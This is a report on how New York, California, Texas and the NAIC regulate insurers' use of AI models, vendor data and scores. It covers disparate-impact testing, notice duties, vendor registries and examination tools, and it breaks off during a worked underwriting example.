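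Estimating race also creates a legal risk for insurers. Regulators or plaintiffs may ask to see the test results, and an insurer that has found a disparity can no longer say it did not know about it. The Academy suggested that Colorado make it optional for auto insurers to submit race estimates, because few companies were likely to have them and some might hesitate to share them. SB21-169 keeps insurers' reports to the state confidential, which reduces the risk but may not remove it.

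The District's approach avoids much of this difficulty. Insurers sent in names, addresses and premiums, and ORCAA estimated race in the same way for every company. No insurer had to keep a file of its customers' probable races, and none could choose the method that made its results look best. However, the regulator has to pay for the analysis, and an insurer learns about a problem only after it has charged the premiums.

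## What New York, California and Texas ask insurers to justify and disclose

Colorado has tried to write one statistical test for all its life insurers but has not finished it. New York lets insurers choose their own tests but expects them to prove that their data and models are lawful before using them. California and Texas have issued much shorter texts. New York, California and Texas all made their demands in letters or bulletins, so the demands have only the legal force of the statutes behind them.

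### New York's burden of proof

The New York State Department of Financial Services issued Insurance Circular Letter No. 7 on July 11, 2024. It covers the underwriting and pricing of insurance policies and annuities, and it applies to health maintenance organizations and the New York State Insurance Fund as well as ordinary insurers (Foley & Lardner, 2024). The law firm Locke Lord notes that the letter does not follow the NAIC's model bulletin, but Alston & Bird (2024) found that the draft letter shared the NAIC's focus on fairness, governance and transparency.

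Under the letter, an insurer should not use external consumer data or an AI system unless it can establish that the data or model is not based in any way on a protected class. The insurer should have this evidence ready before it charges anyone, whereas normally a regulator who objects to a price has to show what is wrong with it.

The insurer also needs an actuarial justification. Its analysis should show that each variable has a clear, rational, statistically significant and not unfairly discriminatory relationship to the risk. Suppose an auto insurer finds that customers with digits in their email addresses have 8% more claims, and the difference is statistically significant. The insurer would still struggle to give a rational explanation for why digits predict accidents. The D.C. insurance department similarly looked for a "rational explanation" behind each rating factor.

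### The three-step assessment

A model can meet both of those conditions and still charge one racial group more. New York therefore expects insurers to carry out an assessment with three steps:

1. Check whether the data or model has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected class or on similarly situated customers. If there is no sign of one, the insurer can stop.
2. If there is an effect, look for a legitimate, lawful and fair reason for it. If there is none, change how the data or model is used and assess it again.
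3. If there is such a reason, search for a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another variable or method that would reasonably meet the same business need. If one exists, switch to it.

The insurer should do this before it starts using a model, at regular intervals afterwards, and whenever it makes a material change. It should document the search in step 3 even if it finds nothing.

For step 1, the department suggests several of the measures described earlier, such as the adverse impact ratio, but sets no limit for any of them. The statistical comparison covers only protected classes that the insurer can identify from its own data or reasonably infer. An insurer could estimate race from names and addresses but has no comparable way to estimate religion or most disabilities. The letter's protection for those groups therefore depends mainly on the insurer's judgment.

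Step 2 may be easy to pass. An insurer that has already shown a variable predicts claims will give that as its legitimate reason for using it, and the letter doesn't explain what "fair" adds to "legitimate" and "lawful". If accurate prediction is enough, nearly every variable with a proper actuarial justification will reach step 3.

That makes the search for alternatives the most important part of the assessment. The idea comes from US civil rights law, under which a worker who challenges a hiring test has to show that the employer could have used a less discriminatory one. New York instead requires the insurer to search for alternatives, which is sensible because an applicant cannot see the model or the data and so cannot test a substitute.

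### Choosing between two variables

Suppose an auto insurer is deciding whether to add low credit scores or frequent hard braking to its pricing model. A quarter of its customers are Black and the rest are White. With either variable, a quarter of all customers would pay a surcharge equal to the extra cost of their claims, and the insurer would set its base price to keep the average premium at $1,000.

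| | Low credit score | Frequent hard braking |
|---|---|---|
| Black customers who pay the surcharge | 40% | 28% |
| White customers who pay the surcharge | 20% | 24% |
| Extra claim costs, and so the surcharge | 30% | 29% |
| Average premium for Black customers | $1,042 | $1,008 |
| Average premium for White customers | $986 | $997 |
| Gap | $56 | $11 |

The insurer prefers credit scores, which predict claims slightly better than hard braking does. At step 1, it finds that Black customers would pay $56 more on average if it used credit scores. At step 2, it explains that customers with low scores cost 30% more to insure. At step 3, it finds that hard braking predicts claims almost as well and shrinks the gap by about 80%. Under the letter, it should use hard braking instead.

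Real choices are usually less clear than this. If heavy brakers cost only 15% more to insure, the insurer would lose a good deal of accuracy, and a competitor that used credit scores could attract the customers who cost it least to insure. Collecting braking data also costs money, and some customers will refuse to install an app. The letter's test is only whether the alternative "reasonably" meets the business need, so two careful insurers could reach opposite conclusions from the same figures.

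The problem is harder if the insurer wants to use both variables. Credit and braking contain different information, so a model with both will probably predict claims better than a model with only one. New York has not set a number for how much accuracy the insurer should give up to reduce the gap.

Sometimes the search for a fairer score will fail, as it did when the FTC tried to build a fairer credit-based score. A New York insurer whose search fails may keep its original score if it can show that it searched. But an insurer that wants to keep its score has little reason to search hard, and a regulator would need the insurer's data to find the alternatives the insurer missed.

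### From draft to final letter

The department published its draft on January 17, 2024 and took comments until March 17, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *NYDFS Issues Proposed Guidance on AI and External Consumer Data Use* (2024). The legal blog Workforce Bulletin reported that respondents included insurers, trade associations, advisory firms and universities. Locke Lord adds that the department also did its own due diligence before finishing the text.

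According to Alston & Bird, the result was a letter that closely follows the draft, with several revisions. The insurer's burden of proof and the three steps remained. The industry therefore had a chance to object before the letter came out, which matters for the dispute over whether a letter should contain such demands.

### What applicants learn about the decision

The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act already requires an insurer to notify an applicant when it takes adverse action based wholly or partly on a consumer report, which is a file that a company such as a credit bureau compiles and sells. The insurer must name the company that supplied the report, state that this company did not make the decision, and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors.

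Adverse action includes a higher price as well as a refusal. In *Safeco Insurance Co. of America v. Burr* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that a new customer is entitled to a notice if she pays more than she would have if the insurer had ignored her credit. The 22-year-old driver from the earlier example is entitled to one because her credit-based score raised her premium from $1,267 to $1,457. Someone whose score left the price unchanged would get no notice, even if customers with excellent credit paid 20% less.

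The federal notice tells the driver where to find the report but does not have to identify the entry that raised her price. It also does not cover data the insurer collects itself. If her premium rose because the insurer's own app recorded hard braking, she would receive no federal notice because no consumer report was involved.

New York's letter says that an insurer should tell applicants and customers whether it uses AI systems in underwriting or pricing and whether it uses data about them from outside vendors. The notice should also say that they can ask for the specific data behind the decision, and whom to contact. If the insurer denies coverage, restricts it or charges more, its reasons should include details of the information it relied on and where that information came from. An insurer cannot excuse a vague answer by saying that a vendor's algorithm is secret.

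The insurer could combine the two notices. The federal part would name the credit bureau and explain how to dispute the report. The New York part might add that two late payments in 2025 raised the premium. With both, the driver could check the payments and challenge them if they were someone else's.

Specific reasons are easy to find in a GLM, where each variable has its own factor, but harder to find in an ensemble of decision trees. Suppose an ensemble charges a customer $190 more than the average driver because of her credit score and her mileage. Replacing her score with an average one would lower her price by $60, and doing the same with her mileage would lower it by $50, but replacing both would lower it by the full $190. The other $80 comes from the combination of the two. An insurer could reasonably name either variable as the main reason, depending on how it divides that $80, and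 the letter doesn't prescribe a method.

The NAIC's model bulletin is much vaguer. Its item on notice does not mention the source of the data or the reasons for a decision.

| Text | Notice about AI or outside data | After a denial or higher price |
|---|---|---|
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | None | Name of the company that supplied the report, and the right to a free copy and to dispute errors |
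| New York letter | Whether the insurer uses AI and vendor data, and the right to ask for the specific data | Details of the information used and its source |
| NAIC bulletin | That AI systems are in use | "Appropriate levels of information" |
| California bulletin | None specified | Specific reasons for an adverse underwriting decision |
| Texas bulletin of 2020 | None specified | Insurers encouraged to let policyholders review and correct data |

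Only the first row is a statute, though some of the others restate duties that state statutes impose.

### California's bulletin and its new survey

California's commissioner, Ricardo Lara, issued Bulletin 2022-5 on June 30, 2022, after a series of complaints about insurers' use of data. The California Department of Insurance's *Insurance Commissioner Ricardo Lara takes action to stop bias and discriminatory use* (2022) lists three allegations the department was looking into. Insurers were said to be sending claims from certain inner-city ZIP codes to their fraud investigators, using facial recognition when deciding whether to pay claims, and collecting biometric and other personal information unrelated to risk for marketing and underwriting.

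McDermott Will & Schulte's *Insurance Regulators Examine Private Passenger Auto Insurance* quotes California's bulletin as requiring insurers to do their own due diligence before they use a rating, underwriting or marketing tool, and to tell consumers the specific reasons for any adverse underwriting decision. The bulletin does not include a three-step assessment. The department also directed companies to train their staff in the relevant laws and reserved the right to audit their algorithms and models. Carlton Fields' *California Throws Shade at Insurance Industry's Use of Big Data and Algorithms* lists geographical and homeownership data among the types of data the department considers suspect.

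California's language on discrimination is the broadest of the three states'. The bulletin warns against using neutral characteristics as a proxy in a way that "results in racial bias, unfair discrimination, or disparate impact". The department relies partly on the Unruh Civil Rights Act, the state's main law against discrimination by businesses, but the California Supreme Court held in 1991 that claims under it generally require intentional discrimination. An insurer whose model has an unintended disparate impact could argue that the act allows what the bulletin warns against, and the department would then have to rely on insurance statutes instead.

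The bulletin matters less for auto pricing, where Proposition 103 already limits insurers to approved factors, than for lines such as life insurance, which have no such list.

The department has been considering more specific rules for years. On September 21, 2022, it held a workshop meant to signal possible changes to its regulations on AI in underwriting, according to the agents' association IIABCal (2022). It also once surveyed more than 50 property and casualty insurers about their automated tools, and Locke Lord suggested the answers might eventually support a new rule.

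A new survey, announced on November 13, 2026, includes some of the same topics. The department is asking insurers how they use and govern AI, what part outside vendors play and how AI affects their operations, Insurance Journal reported. Answers are due on December 30. Consumers, researchers and companies can take part in a virtual workshop on December 15, which will also cover human oversight and privacy.

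The department's headline for the announcement, in the California Department of Insurance's *2026 Press Releases* (2026), describes an effort "to establish consumer safeguards", but the department will use the results to decide whether it needs further safeguards, transparency standards or guidance. Jane Kim, not Lara, will probably make that decision, because she will take office within days of the survey's deadline. Kim claimed victory in the November election for commissioner and plans to review Lara's insurance reforms, according to Jergler (2026), in *Incoming California Commissioner Kim to Review Lara's Insurance Reforms*.

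### Accuracy in Texas

Texas started with a narrower problem, that an insurer's data may be wrong. In *Letter from Commissioner Sullivan about material changes*, sent to insurers, Kent Sullivan, then the state's commissioner, described reports of insurers buying estimates of the age of customers' roofs. Some vendors based these estimates on building permits, but many Texas cities don't require a permit to replace a roof. If a family in one of those cities replaced the roof of a 1995 house in 2018, the vendor's record in 2020 would show a 25-year-old roof instead of a two-year-old one, and the family might pay too much or lose some of its coverage.

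The Texas Department of Insurance's *Commissioner's Bulletin # B-0036-20* (2020) reminds insurers that they are responsible for the accuracy of the data they use in rating, underwriting and claims, even if someone else supplied it. The department may take action if inaccurate data harms policyholders. It encourages insurers to let policyholders review and correct their data, but does not require them to.

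Accuracy is a less ambitious goal than New York's, but it is easier to enforce because anyone can check the age of a roof without first choosing a definition of fairness. The bulletin doesn't help a customer whose data is correct but whose price is high because a variable stands in for race. In its June 2026 bulletin on AI, the department goes further and says it expects a person to review consequential decisions.

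### The insurer carve-out in Texas's AI law

In 2025, the Texas legislature passed a general law on AI, House Bill 149, which took effect on January 1, 2026. Under the state's *Business and Commerce Code*, nobody may develop or deploy an AI system with the intent to unlawfully discriminate against a protected class. A disparate impact alone is not enough to prove intent.

That section does not apply to insurers providing insurance services if they are subject to the state's insurance laws on unfair discrimination or unfair practices. The exemption also covers developers of AI systems that insurers use. The law also gives no agency other than the Department of Insurance authority over the business of insurance. An auto insurer's pricing model is therefore exempt, and so is the company that built it. A system the insurer uses to screen job applicants is probably not exempt, since hiring is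 not an insurance service.

An earlier version of the bill helps explain the exemption. That version regulated "high-risk" systems and had no exemption for insurers' actuarial practices, as the law firm Mitchell Williams pointed out. The Texas Insurance Code lets insurers consider age, gender, location and disability if they have sound actuarial reasons, so an insurer that priced by age could have complied with the code but violated that version of the bill.

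The final law is much narrower, so insurers gained less from the exemption than it seems. The exemption spares them a ban on intentional discrimination, which few would have breached by using an ordinary pricing model. Their main gain was having a single regulator. Consumers also lose little for now, but if the legislature later strengthens the general law and keeps the exemption, insurance customers would miss out on the new protection.

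### Whether a letter can create a duty

Insurers can reasonably object that if a commissioner can create duties by letter, the public notice and comment period that normally precedes a regulation means little. New York exempts interpretive statements from its rulemaking procedure only when they have no legal effect of their own, and California forbids agencies from enforcing general rules they have not formally adopted.

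Insurance Journal (2020) reported on the first version of the Texas Department of Insurance's data bulletin on September 10, 2020. By the end of the month, the department had revised the bulletin to make clear that it imposes no new obligations on insurers, but kept the warnings about accuracy and enforcement. The department's position, then, is that the duty already existed in the Insurance Code and the bulletin only points to it. Wisconsin's version of the model bulletin, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Insurance* (Houdek, 2025), likewise states that decisions made with AI must comply with existing law.

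This answer works well for Texas, where charging someone for an old roof she doesn't have would violate any rating law. It also works for most of California's bulletin, because state law already entitles consumers to reasons for an adverse underwriting decision.

New York's letter is harder to defend in this way. Hinshaw & Culbertson's *NYSDFS Issues Final Circular for Insurers on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes it as guidance that nevertheless "imposes significant obligations" and signals what the department will enforce. Alston & Bird call the three-step assessment "mandatory", although the letter mostly uses "should". New York's Insurance Law bans unfair discrimination but does not expressly require a search for a less discriminatory alternative. If an insurer skipped the search, the department would still have to prove that the insurer's prices or decisions violated a statute.

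The department can reply that the letter describes the evidence it would find convincing. An insurer that needs approval for its rates has to persuade the department anyway, and it helps to know in advance what evidence to bring. This is a good reason to issue the letter as advice, but a weaker reason to penalize an insurer solely for not following it. A state that wants that power needs a regulation or a statute. California is using a formal process for a different question. In September 2026, Lara proposed ending the use of marital status in auto insurance rates, a change to the list of permitted factors that would bind every auto insurer in the state.

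## Control of data and models bought from vendors

Under New York's letter, an insurer cannot excuse a vague explanation by pointing to a vendor's secret algorithm. But an insurer that buys a score may not know how the vendor calculated it, and the state insurance department may not know either. Many companies that sell scores, data and models to insurers have no insurance license, so the department usually has to reach them through those insurers.

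### From a phone app to a premium

Suppose a weather app on the 22-year-old driver's phone records how and where she travels. The app's owner sells the trip records to a data broker, which matches them to her name and address. A scoring company buys the matched records and gives her a driving score of 38 out of 100. Her insurer buys the score and multiplies her premium by 1.12, which raises it from $1,267 to $1,419.

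| Step | Driver can see | Insurer can see | Insurance department can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| App records her trips | The permission she gave | Nothing | Nothing |
| Broker matches the trips to her | Her file, if it counts as a consumer report | Usually nothing | Usually nothing |
| Scoring company calculates 38 | Perhaps the score, but not the formula | The score and any documents the vendor supplies | The formula, if the vendor files it or hands it over |
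| Insurer applies the factor of 1.12 | At most, a notice that the score raised her price | Everything | The factor, through a rate filing or an examination |

A mistake at the second step is the hardest to catch. If the broker has attributed to her the trips of a previous tenant at her address, the insurer will probably not notice. Such mistakes affect few customers, so the score can still predict accidents well when the insurer compares it with its own claims.

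The insurer can carry out some of its duties without the vendor's help. For example, it can estimate its customers' race and measure whether the score raises one group's premiums more than another's. But it needs the vendor to explain a low score, correct an error in a trip record or find which input to the score causes a racial gap.

Even accurate data can lead to an unlawful price. Nevada regulator Gennady Stolyarov described a vendor that supplied traffic violation records from several states' motor vehicle departments. Insurers used the records without understanding which violations Nevada law let them charge for, according to the minutes in the NAIC's *Third-Party Data and Models (H) Working Group* (2026).

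### Contracts that limit disclosure

Some insurers have signed contracts that restrict what they can show a regulator. In its surveys, the NAIC asked companies whether they used third-party data, scores or models under a contract that would "limit disclosure or otherwise limit transparency to regulators". Cole and colleagues report that about 16% of homeowners insurers and 12% of health insurers said yes, compared with 2% to 4% of life insurers, depending on the use. That is roughly 31 homeowners insurers, 11 health insurers and three to six life insurers. The NAIC did not include this question in its earlier survey of auto insurers.

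Life insurers were less likely to use AI, but this explains little of the difference. Among companies using, planning to use or exploring AI, the figures would be about 23% for homeowners insurers and at most 7% for life insurers. The wording of the question may explain more. Homeowners insurers were asked specifically about a regulator's review of a rate filing, and states mostly do not review life insurers' rates this way. A life insurer may therefore never have had to find out what its contracts forbid. Cole and colleagues suggest that disclosure may be less of a concern in life insurance, but want more research before drawing firm conclusions.

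A contract with a vendor cannot take away a department's legal power to examine an insurer, but the insurer cannot hand over a formula that the vendor never gave it.

### The insurer's responsibility for what it buys

States currently deal with vendors by holding insurers responsible for what they buy. Under the model bulletin, an insurer's AI program should cover vendors' systems as well as its own. The NAIC expects insurers to do due diligence on vendors and their products to make sure the resulting decisions will meet the legal standards that apply to the insurer.

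The bulletin also suggests two contract terms. One gives the insurer the right to audit the vendor or to receive a qualified auditor's report. The other requires the vendor to cooperate when regulators ask about the insurer's use of the vendor's product. The insurer's program should also cover how the insurer exercises these rights.

Both terms come with the condition "where appropriate and available". If a vendor refuses an audit, the audit term is arguably not available, and the insurer can still buy the score without departing from the bulletin. The insurer would still be liable if the score produced an unlawful price.

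Colorado's regulation is binding but focuses less on vendor contracts. An insurer must document how it selects vendors and, as Cole and colleagues note, remains ultimately responsible for them. To list a purchased score in its inventory, the insurer must get a reasonably detailed description of it from the vendor, regardless of the contract's terms.

New York's letter includes audit and cooperation terms much like the NAIC's. The state also expects insurers to understand the tools they buy and to report incorrect information to the vendor. An insurer may not rely solely on a vendor's claim that its product does not discriminate.

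### The NAIC's proposed vendor registry

The NAIC is developing a more direct way to oversee vendors. Regulators from Colorado, Florida, Iowa, Pennsylvania and Vermont wrote the first draft of a framework, which the NAIC published in December 2025. It drew 23 comment letters, many of them opposed to mandatory registration. By March 2026, the working group had reached a consensus to start with a registry focused on governance and to cover pricing and underwriting first, according to the NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026) for that month. The second draft, the NAIC's *Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2026), came out on July 8 and is much narrower than the first.

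| | December 2025 draft | July 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Mandatory before insurers use the product | Voluntary |
| Types of insurance | Property and casualty, life, health | Property and casualty |
| Uses | Pricing, underwriting, claims, medical utilization review, marketing, fraud detection | Pricing and underwriting |
| Regulators' review of governance | Required for full registration | No approval step |
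| If a vendor withholds information | State may disallow the model | State may forbid insurers to use the data or model |

A vendor that registered would name its owners, its responsible officers and the insurers that buy from it. It would describe each model's purpose, assumptions, inputs, limitations, performance and validation. It would also document the accuracy, completeness, timeliness and lineage of its data, and how well the data represent the population. Regulators could then request further information, including change logs and the results of any tests for bias. The vendor would have to report material changes to a model or dataset and update its documents every year.

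The customer list may be the most useful part. If Maryland found that the driving score matched people to the wrong trips, regulators in other states could look up which of their insurers had bought it. Today, each department would have to ask its insurers one by one.

Every year, a senior leader with technical expertise would attest that the vendor's governance program works and that its products comply with insurance law in every state where insurers use them for pricing and underwriting. The second claim is hard to make honestly because whether a score is lawful depends on the state and on how the insurer uses it. A credit-based score that is legal for home insurance in Pennsylvania is illegal for the same use in Maryland, and the vendor may not know which customers' premiums the score affects.

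Registration under the July draft is voluntary for vendors, but if an insurer used an unregistered vendor's model, the state could ask to see it in the insurer's rate filing or in a separate one. A vendor that refused to show its model could lose its customers in that state, although regulators might hesitate to ban a score that half the market uses, because insurers would have to replace it in their prices all at once. The draft says that it does not change any state's filing requirements, so a state with little power to demand models today would gain little from the draft alone.

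One consumer protection became weaker between the drafts. The December draft would have required vendors to "allow consumers to access and correct records". The July draft would have required them only to explain how consumers can do so, and a vendor could perhaps comply by stating that it doesn't allow access or corrections.

The working group heard from commenters on August 12, according to the NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026) for the summer meeting. The NAIC's *2026 Charges* (2026) lists another session on November 16, during the Fall National Meeting. No public record seems to show that the NAIC has adopted the framework, so the registry is best treated as a proposal. Even if the NAIC adopts the framework, a state that lacks the power to demand a vendor's model or keep it confidential may need a new statute.

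### Rating and advisory organizations

States already license one kind of supplier, advisory organizations, which pool claims data from many insurers and publish expected claim costs. Insurers use these costs as a starting point for their own prices. Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, is the best-known example. Older rating organizations filed complete rates for their members. States license both because competitors that share data could also use the arrangement to fix prices.

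The insurance department can examine a licensed organization and revoke its license. A registered vendor would only promise to answer questions on time, and the main sanction would fall on its customers. Both NAIC drafts exclude companies that already hold a license from the definition of a vendor. Two companies selling similar models could therefore face different rules because only one of them also pools claims data.

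Requiring every vendor to hold a full license would close that gap, but it would be burdensome. Laura Panesso of ISO/Verisk told the working group that there are probably hundreds of data and model vendors, and possibly thousands. Lindsey Stephani of NAMIC pointed to a less burdensome alternative. Some states already let unlicensed companies file models directly with the regulator, through the electronic system that insurers use for their rates.

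### Trade secrets, repeated reviews and small insurers

Vendors worry most about their trade secrets. Panesso said that a model can take months or years to develop, and that making it public through a filing could damage the vendor's business. This is a real risk because state open-records laws differ. In 2004, California's Supreme Court held that insurers could not use trade-secret law to keep certain ZIP-code data from the public after filing it under Proposition 103.

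Under the July draft, the NAIC would treat everything in the registry as confidential and share information that a vendor marks as confidential only with states that have the authority to protect it. This would give vendors a reason to register, but regulators in states with strong open-records laws might see less than regulators elsewhere, and customers would not see the registry at all. Regulators need the formula to test a score, but customers mostly need to know which facts about them it used and how to correct those facts. States could require vendors to publish that information without revealing the formula.

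Repeated reviews are another complaint. J.P. Wieske of the American InsurTech Council, a trade group for insurance technology, was concerned about the cost of complying in all 50 states and favored a shared process. With the registry, a vendor would not have to send its governance documents to every department. But each state's rules on rate filings would remain, so a vendor selling in 40 states might still face 40 reviews of the same model.

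ACLI, the life insurers' trade group, argued that the first draft lacked statutory authority and did not identify a clear regulatory gap. The objection about authority was strong against mandatory registration, but it is weaker against the July draft, under which vendors join voluntarily and the ban applies to insurers, whom states do regulate. The claim that there is no gap is hard to reconcile with reports by some homeowners and health insurers of contracts that limit disclosure.

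The present system works less well for small insurers. A large insurer can make audit rights a condition of the purchase. Erica Everson of the Automotive Education & Policy Institute told the working group that insurers have paid vendors $500,000 to $600,000 to develop software for them. A small insurer that provides a tiny share of a vendor's revenue will probably have to accept the standard contract. It may also have too few claims to tell whether poor results come from a bad score or from chance.

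The insurers' own representatives emphasized access to vendors' technology more than bargaining power. Kristin Abbott of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association feared that vendors whose main business is not with US insurers would leave the market instead of complying. Scott Harrison, also of the InsurTech Council, thought small and midsize companies would get new technology most efficiently by doing their own due diligence. Doug Ommen, Iowa's commissioner, hoped registration would help small companies rely on outside models. Registration could save them from each collecting the same documents, but the July draft would still require each insurer to check that a model suits its own customers.

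Consumer advocates want direct oversight. Everson called registration "absolutely necessary" and said that when regulators receive complaints about claim payments, they reply that they have no mandate to investigate how insurers calculated the payments. Eric Ellsworth of Consumers' Checkbook, a nonprofit that rates services, compared registration to the forms a vendor already fills in for a new client. The comparison is persuasive for the registration form but less so for the attestation, which exposes a vendor to liability if it is wrong. Ellsworth also warned against limiting the framework to a few uses before anyone knows where the risks are.

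### A language model inside an underwriting tool

Suppose a homeowners insurer buys an underwriting tool from a startup. The tool sends each house inspection report to a general-purpose language model run by another company, with a prompt to rate the roof. For one house, the model returns "poor". The startup's software combines this rating with the age of the house and recommends that the insurer reject the application.

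The startup would be a vendor under the July draft, because its tool gives the insurer an accept-or-decline recommendation. The language model's developer is harder to classify. The draft defines an underwriting model as one "designed to inform or automate" an insurer's decisions, and the developer built its model to answer questions on almost any subject. But underwriting data includes "output from other models supplied by third-parties", so the rating of "poor" is probably data, and the developer might count as a data vendor. The same reading would cover other outside models that turn documents into structured data for underwriters.

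Even if the definition covers the developer, it has little reason to register. Insurers are a small part of its business, and it may be unable to document the accuracy and lineage of training data drawn from much of the internet. Abbott's warning about vendors that would not comply is more plausible for this developer than for a company that sells only insurance scores.

The model bulletin defines a third party more broadly, as any outside organization that provides "services, data, or other resources related to AI", which includes both the startup and the developer. But the insurer has a contract only with the startup, so its audit rights cover only the startup unless the startup has obtained similar rights from the developer.

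The insurer can still test what the tool does. It could keep 500 old inspection reports and run them through the tool after every update. If 30 roofs change from "fair" to "poor", 6% of the ratings have changed without the insurer changing a rule. It could also change only the owner's name or the street in each report and check whether the rating changes, which might reveal a racial effect without access to the training data. Both tests depend on knowing when the model has changed. An unregistered developer would have no duty to report an update, so the insurer would need the startup to keep using the same version of the model or give notice before switching.

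## How regulators inspect insurers' models

A state can inspect a pricing model by reviewing the rate filing before the insurer uses the model, or by examining the insurer afterwards. Auto and home pricing models may go through both. A life insurer's underwriting model is usually inspected only in an examination, if at all, and examiners have had no standard questions to ask about it. The NAIC has been writing those questions in its Evaluation Tool, which 12 states piloted in 2026.

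### Rate filings

Auto and home insurers justify their prices in a rate filing, which contains the rating factors, the rules for applying them and the supporting statistics. Under prior approval, an insurer cannot charge the new rates until the state insurance department approves the filing. In many prior-approval states, the rates take effect automatically if the department does not act within a set period, often 30 or 60 days. Under file-and-use, the insurer can charge the new rates without approval, and the department can object later.

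Suppose a mistake in a model adds $30 a year to each of 10,000 customers' premiums. Under prior approval, the department can stop the mistake before anyone pays, but only if someone there can find it before the deadline. Under file-and-use, a reviewer might find it three months after the rates take effect. By then, about a quarter of the customers have renewed and overpaid by $75,000 in total, and whether they get it back depends on state law.

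For a GLM, the reviewer can start with the individual factors. The 15% surcharge for a low credit score in the earlier example corresponds to a weight of 0.14 in the model. If the standard error is 0.03, the data are consistent with surcharges from about 8% to 22%. The data therefore support a filed surcharge of 15%, but an insurer that files 30% has to explain why it departed from its own model.

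The NAIC's guide for reviewing insurers' models began as a draft that Prince and Schwarcz criticized in 2019. Under the guide, reviewers ask where the data came from, how the insurer chose its variables, and why each one would plausibly affect losses. They can ask how well the model predicts claims on policies the insurer did not use to build it. One common check is to sort those policies into ten groups by predicted cost and see whether actual costs rise from group to group.

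For an ensemble of decision trees, the reviewer depends more on charts that show how the predicted cost changes with one variable. These charts can mislead when variables are correlated, because they may include impossible combinations, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of driving experience.

Even a competent review of this kind can miss a racial disparity, so the D.C. insurance department went on to collect data on actual premiums.

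Insurers often file the same model in many states. So that states don't each have to repeat the technical work, NAIC specialists review the model at a state's request and write a report, which regulators in other participating states can read in confidence. Each state still decides whether its own law allows the model.

### Models that escape filing

Life insurers file their policy forms, but no general rule requires them to file the models that sort applicants into risk classes. This is a large gap because many of those models run without human intervention.

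Regulators also don't review many underwriting rules for auto and home insurance in advance, although some states require insurers to file them. Underwriting can be hard to separate from pricing. Suppose an insurance group owns two auto insurers, with base premiums of $800 and $1,000. Both apply the same factors to the 22-year-old driver, so she would pay $1,267 at the first company and $1,584 at the second. If a model places her with the second, she pays $317 more a year. Both companies may have filed their rates properly, but in some states nobody at the insurance department has seen the model that assigned her to one of them.

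### Examinations after use

In a financial examination, a state checks whether an insurer can pay its claims. Each state usually examines the insurers based there at least once every five years. In a market conduct examination, regulators check how an insurer treats its customers. Most states have no fixed schedule for these and start one when complaints or unusual data suggest a problem. The examiners may cover the whole business or only one practice, such as underwriting, and the insurer usually pays for their work.

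Market conduct examiners traditionally draw a random sample of files and count the errors. The NAIC's *Market Regulation Handbook* uses a benchmark error rate of 7% for claims and 10% for most other practices. This method works better for mistakes by people than for mistakes by software. Suppose a model misreads one type of court record and overcharges 1% of an insurer's 300,000 customers. A random sample of 100 files has a 37% chance of including none of the 3,000 affected customers, and if it includes one or two, the error rate is still far below 10%. Because software usually makes the same mistake every time, an examiner who finds one such file should trace the cause and have the insurer search for every affected customer.

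To do that, the examiner has to know that the model exists and what data it uses. The Evaluation Tool collects these and other basic facts.

### The four exhibits

The Evaluation Tool consists of four questionnaires, or exhibits, that supplement the NAIC's existing handbooks. The details below come from version 5.0, which the NAIC (2026) presented on August 31.

| Exhibit | Subject | What the insurer provides |
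|---|---|---|
| A | Extent of AI use | Counts of AI systems and models in 13 areas of the business, and a model inventory |
| B | AI program | A narrative, or a checklist of 16 topics with the document and page that deal with each |
| C | High-risk models | Answers to 15 questions about each model the regulator selects |
| D | Data | The use and source of 25 types of data, such as income, driving behavior and aerial images |

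In Exhibit A, the insurer reports how many AI systems it uses in areas such as underwriting, ratemaking and claims, and how many are new. It separately counts models with a direct consumer impact and models with a material financial impact. It also submits an inventory that gives each model's use, its effect on consumers and finances, and the insurer's rating of its risk before controls. An insurer that already keeps an inventory can offer that instead of filling in the exhibit.

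Under the definitions, a model has a direct consumer impact if it makes a decision or suggests one to a person. A system that only provides information is "support" and does not count. For example, an underwriter might use a language model's summary of medical records to choose an applicant's risk class. The insurer could classify the model as support, even though an invented diagnosis in the summary could raise the applicant's premium. Exhibit A may therefore leave many document-processing tools out of the consumer columns.

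In Exhibit B, the insurer describes its AI program, including who runs it, what the board receives, and whether the people who validate a model are independent of those who built it. For systems that directly affect consumers, the insurer also has to say how it finds and corrects errors, whether a person is involved, and whether it cut staff when it introduced the system. The NAIC states that these questions do not create new requirements for an AI program.

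Exhibit C covers individual models in the most detail. The insurer gives the model's version number, launch date, developer, limitations and date of the last test. It also describes how it tested for accuracy, drift and unfair discrimination, and lists any regulatory action over its use of the model. It does not have to submit the model or the data used in the tests, so an examiner who wants to check the insurer's account has to ask for them separately.

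In Exhibit D, the insurer lists the data used to train, test and operate its models. The types include race and ethnicity, credit-based and other risk scores, ZIP codes, social media, and voice analysis. A regulator can also request a data dictionary, which defines every variable in a dataset. Regulators can use a list of variables to identify possible proxies, but not to determine how strongly they affect anyone's price.

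### Who receives it, and how far the questions go

Regulators choose whether to use the Evaluation Tool and can change or add questions. They use the handbooks, not the tool, to guide their choice of insurers. An examiner may begin with Exhibit A and stop there if an insurer makes little use of AI or uses it only for low-risk tasks. Regulators can also return to the ordinary handbook procedures if the insurer's use of AI falls outside the scope of the examination, such as when they are investigating only claims and the insurer uses AI only in marketing.

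An earlier draft, in the NAIC's *AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* (2026), included a guide to choosing exhibits. Regulators concerned about complaints would use Exhibit B, those concerned about earlier enforcement actions would use Exhibit C, and those looking for adverse consumer outcomes would use all four exhibits.

The NAIC says the requesting state will keep the answers confidential under its own laws, and regulators should cite those laws when they ask for information. This protection is usually clearest in a formal examination, because state examination statutes commonly protect examiners' working papers. According to Foley & Lardner's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*, regulators planned to rely on their examination authority during the pilot, and some states could make participation mandatory.

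### An underwriting model under examination

Suppose a state is examining how a life insurer underwrites its 20,000 applications a year. In Exhibit A, the insurer reports two AI systems in underwriting, one of them new. The new system uses an ensemble of decision trees to assign risk classes. It makes 14,000 decisions without human involvement and sends the other 6,000 to underwriters with a recommendation.

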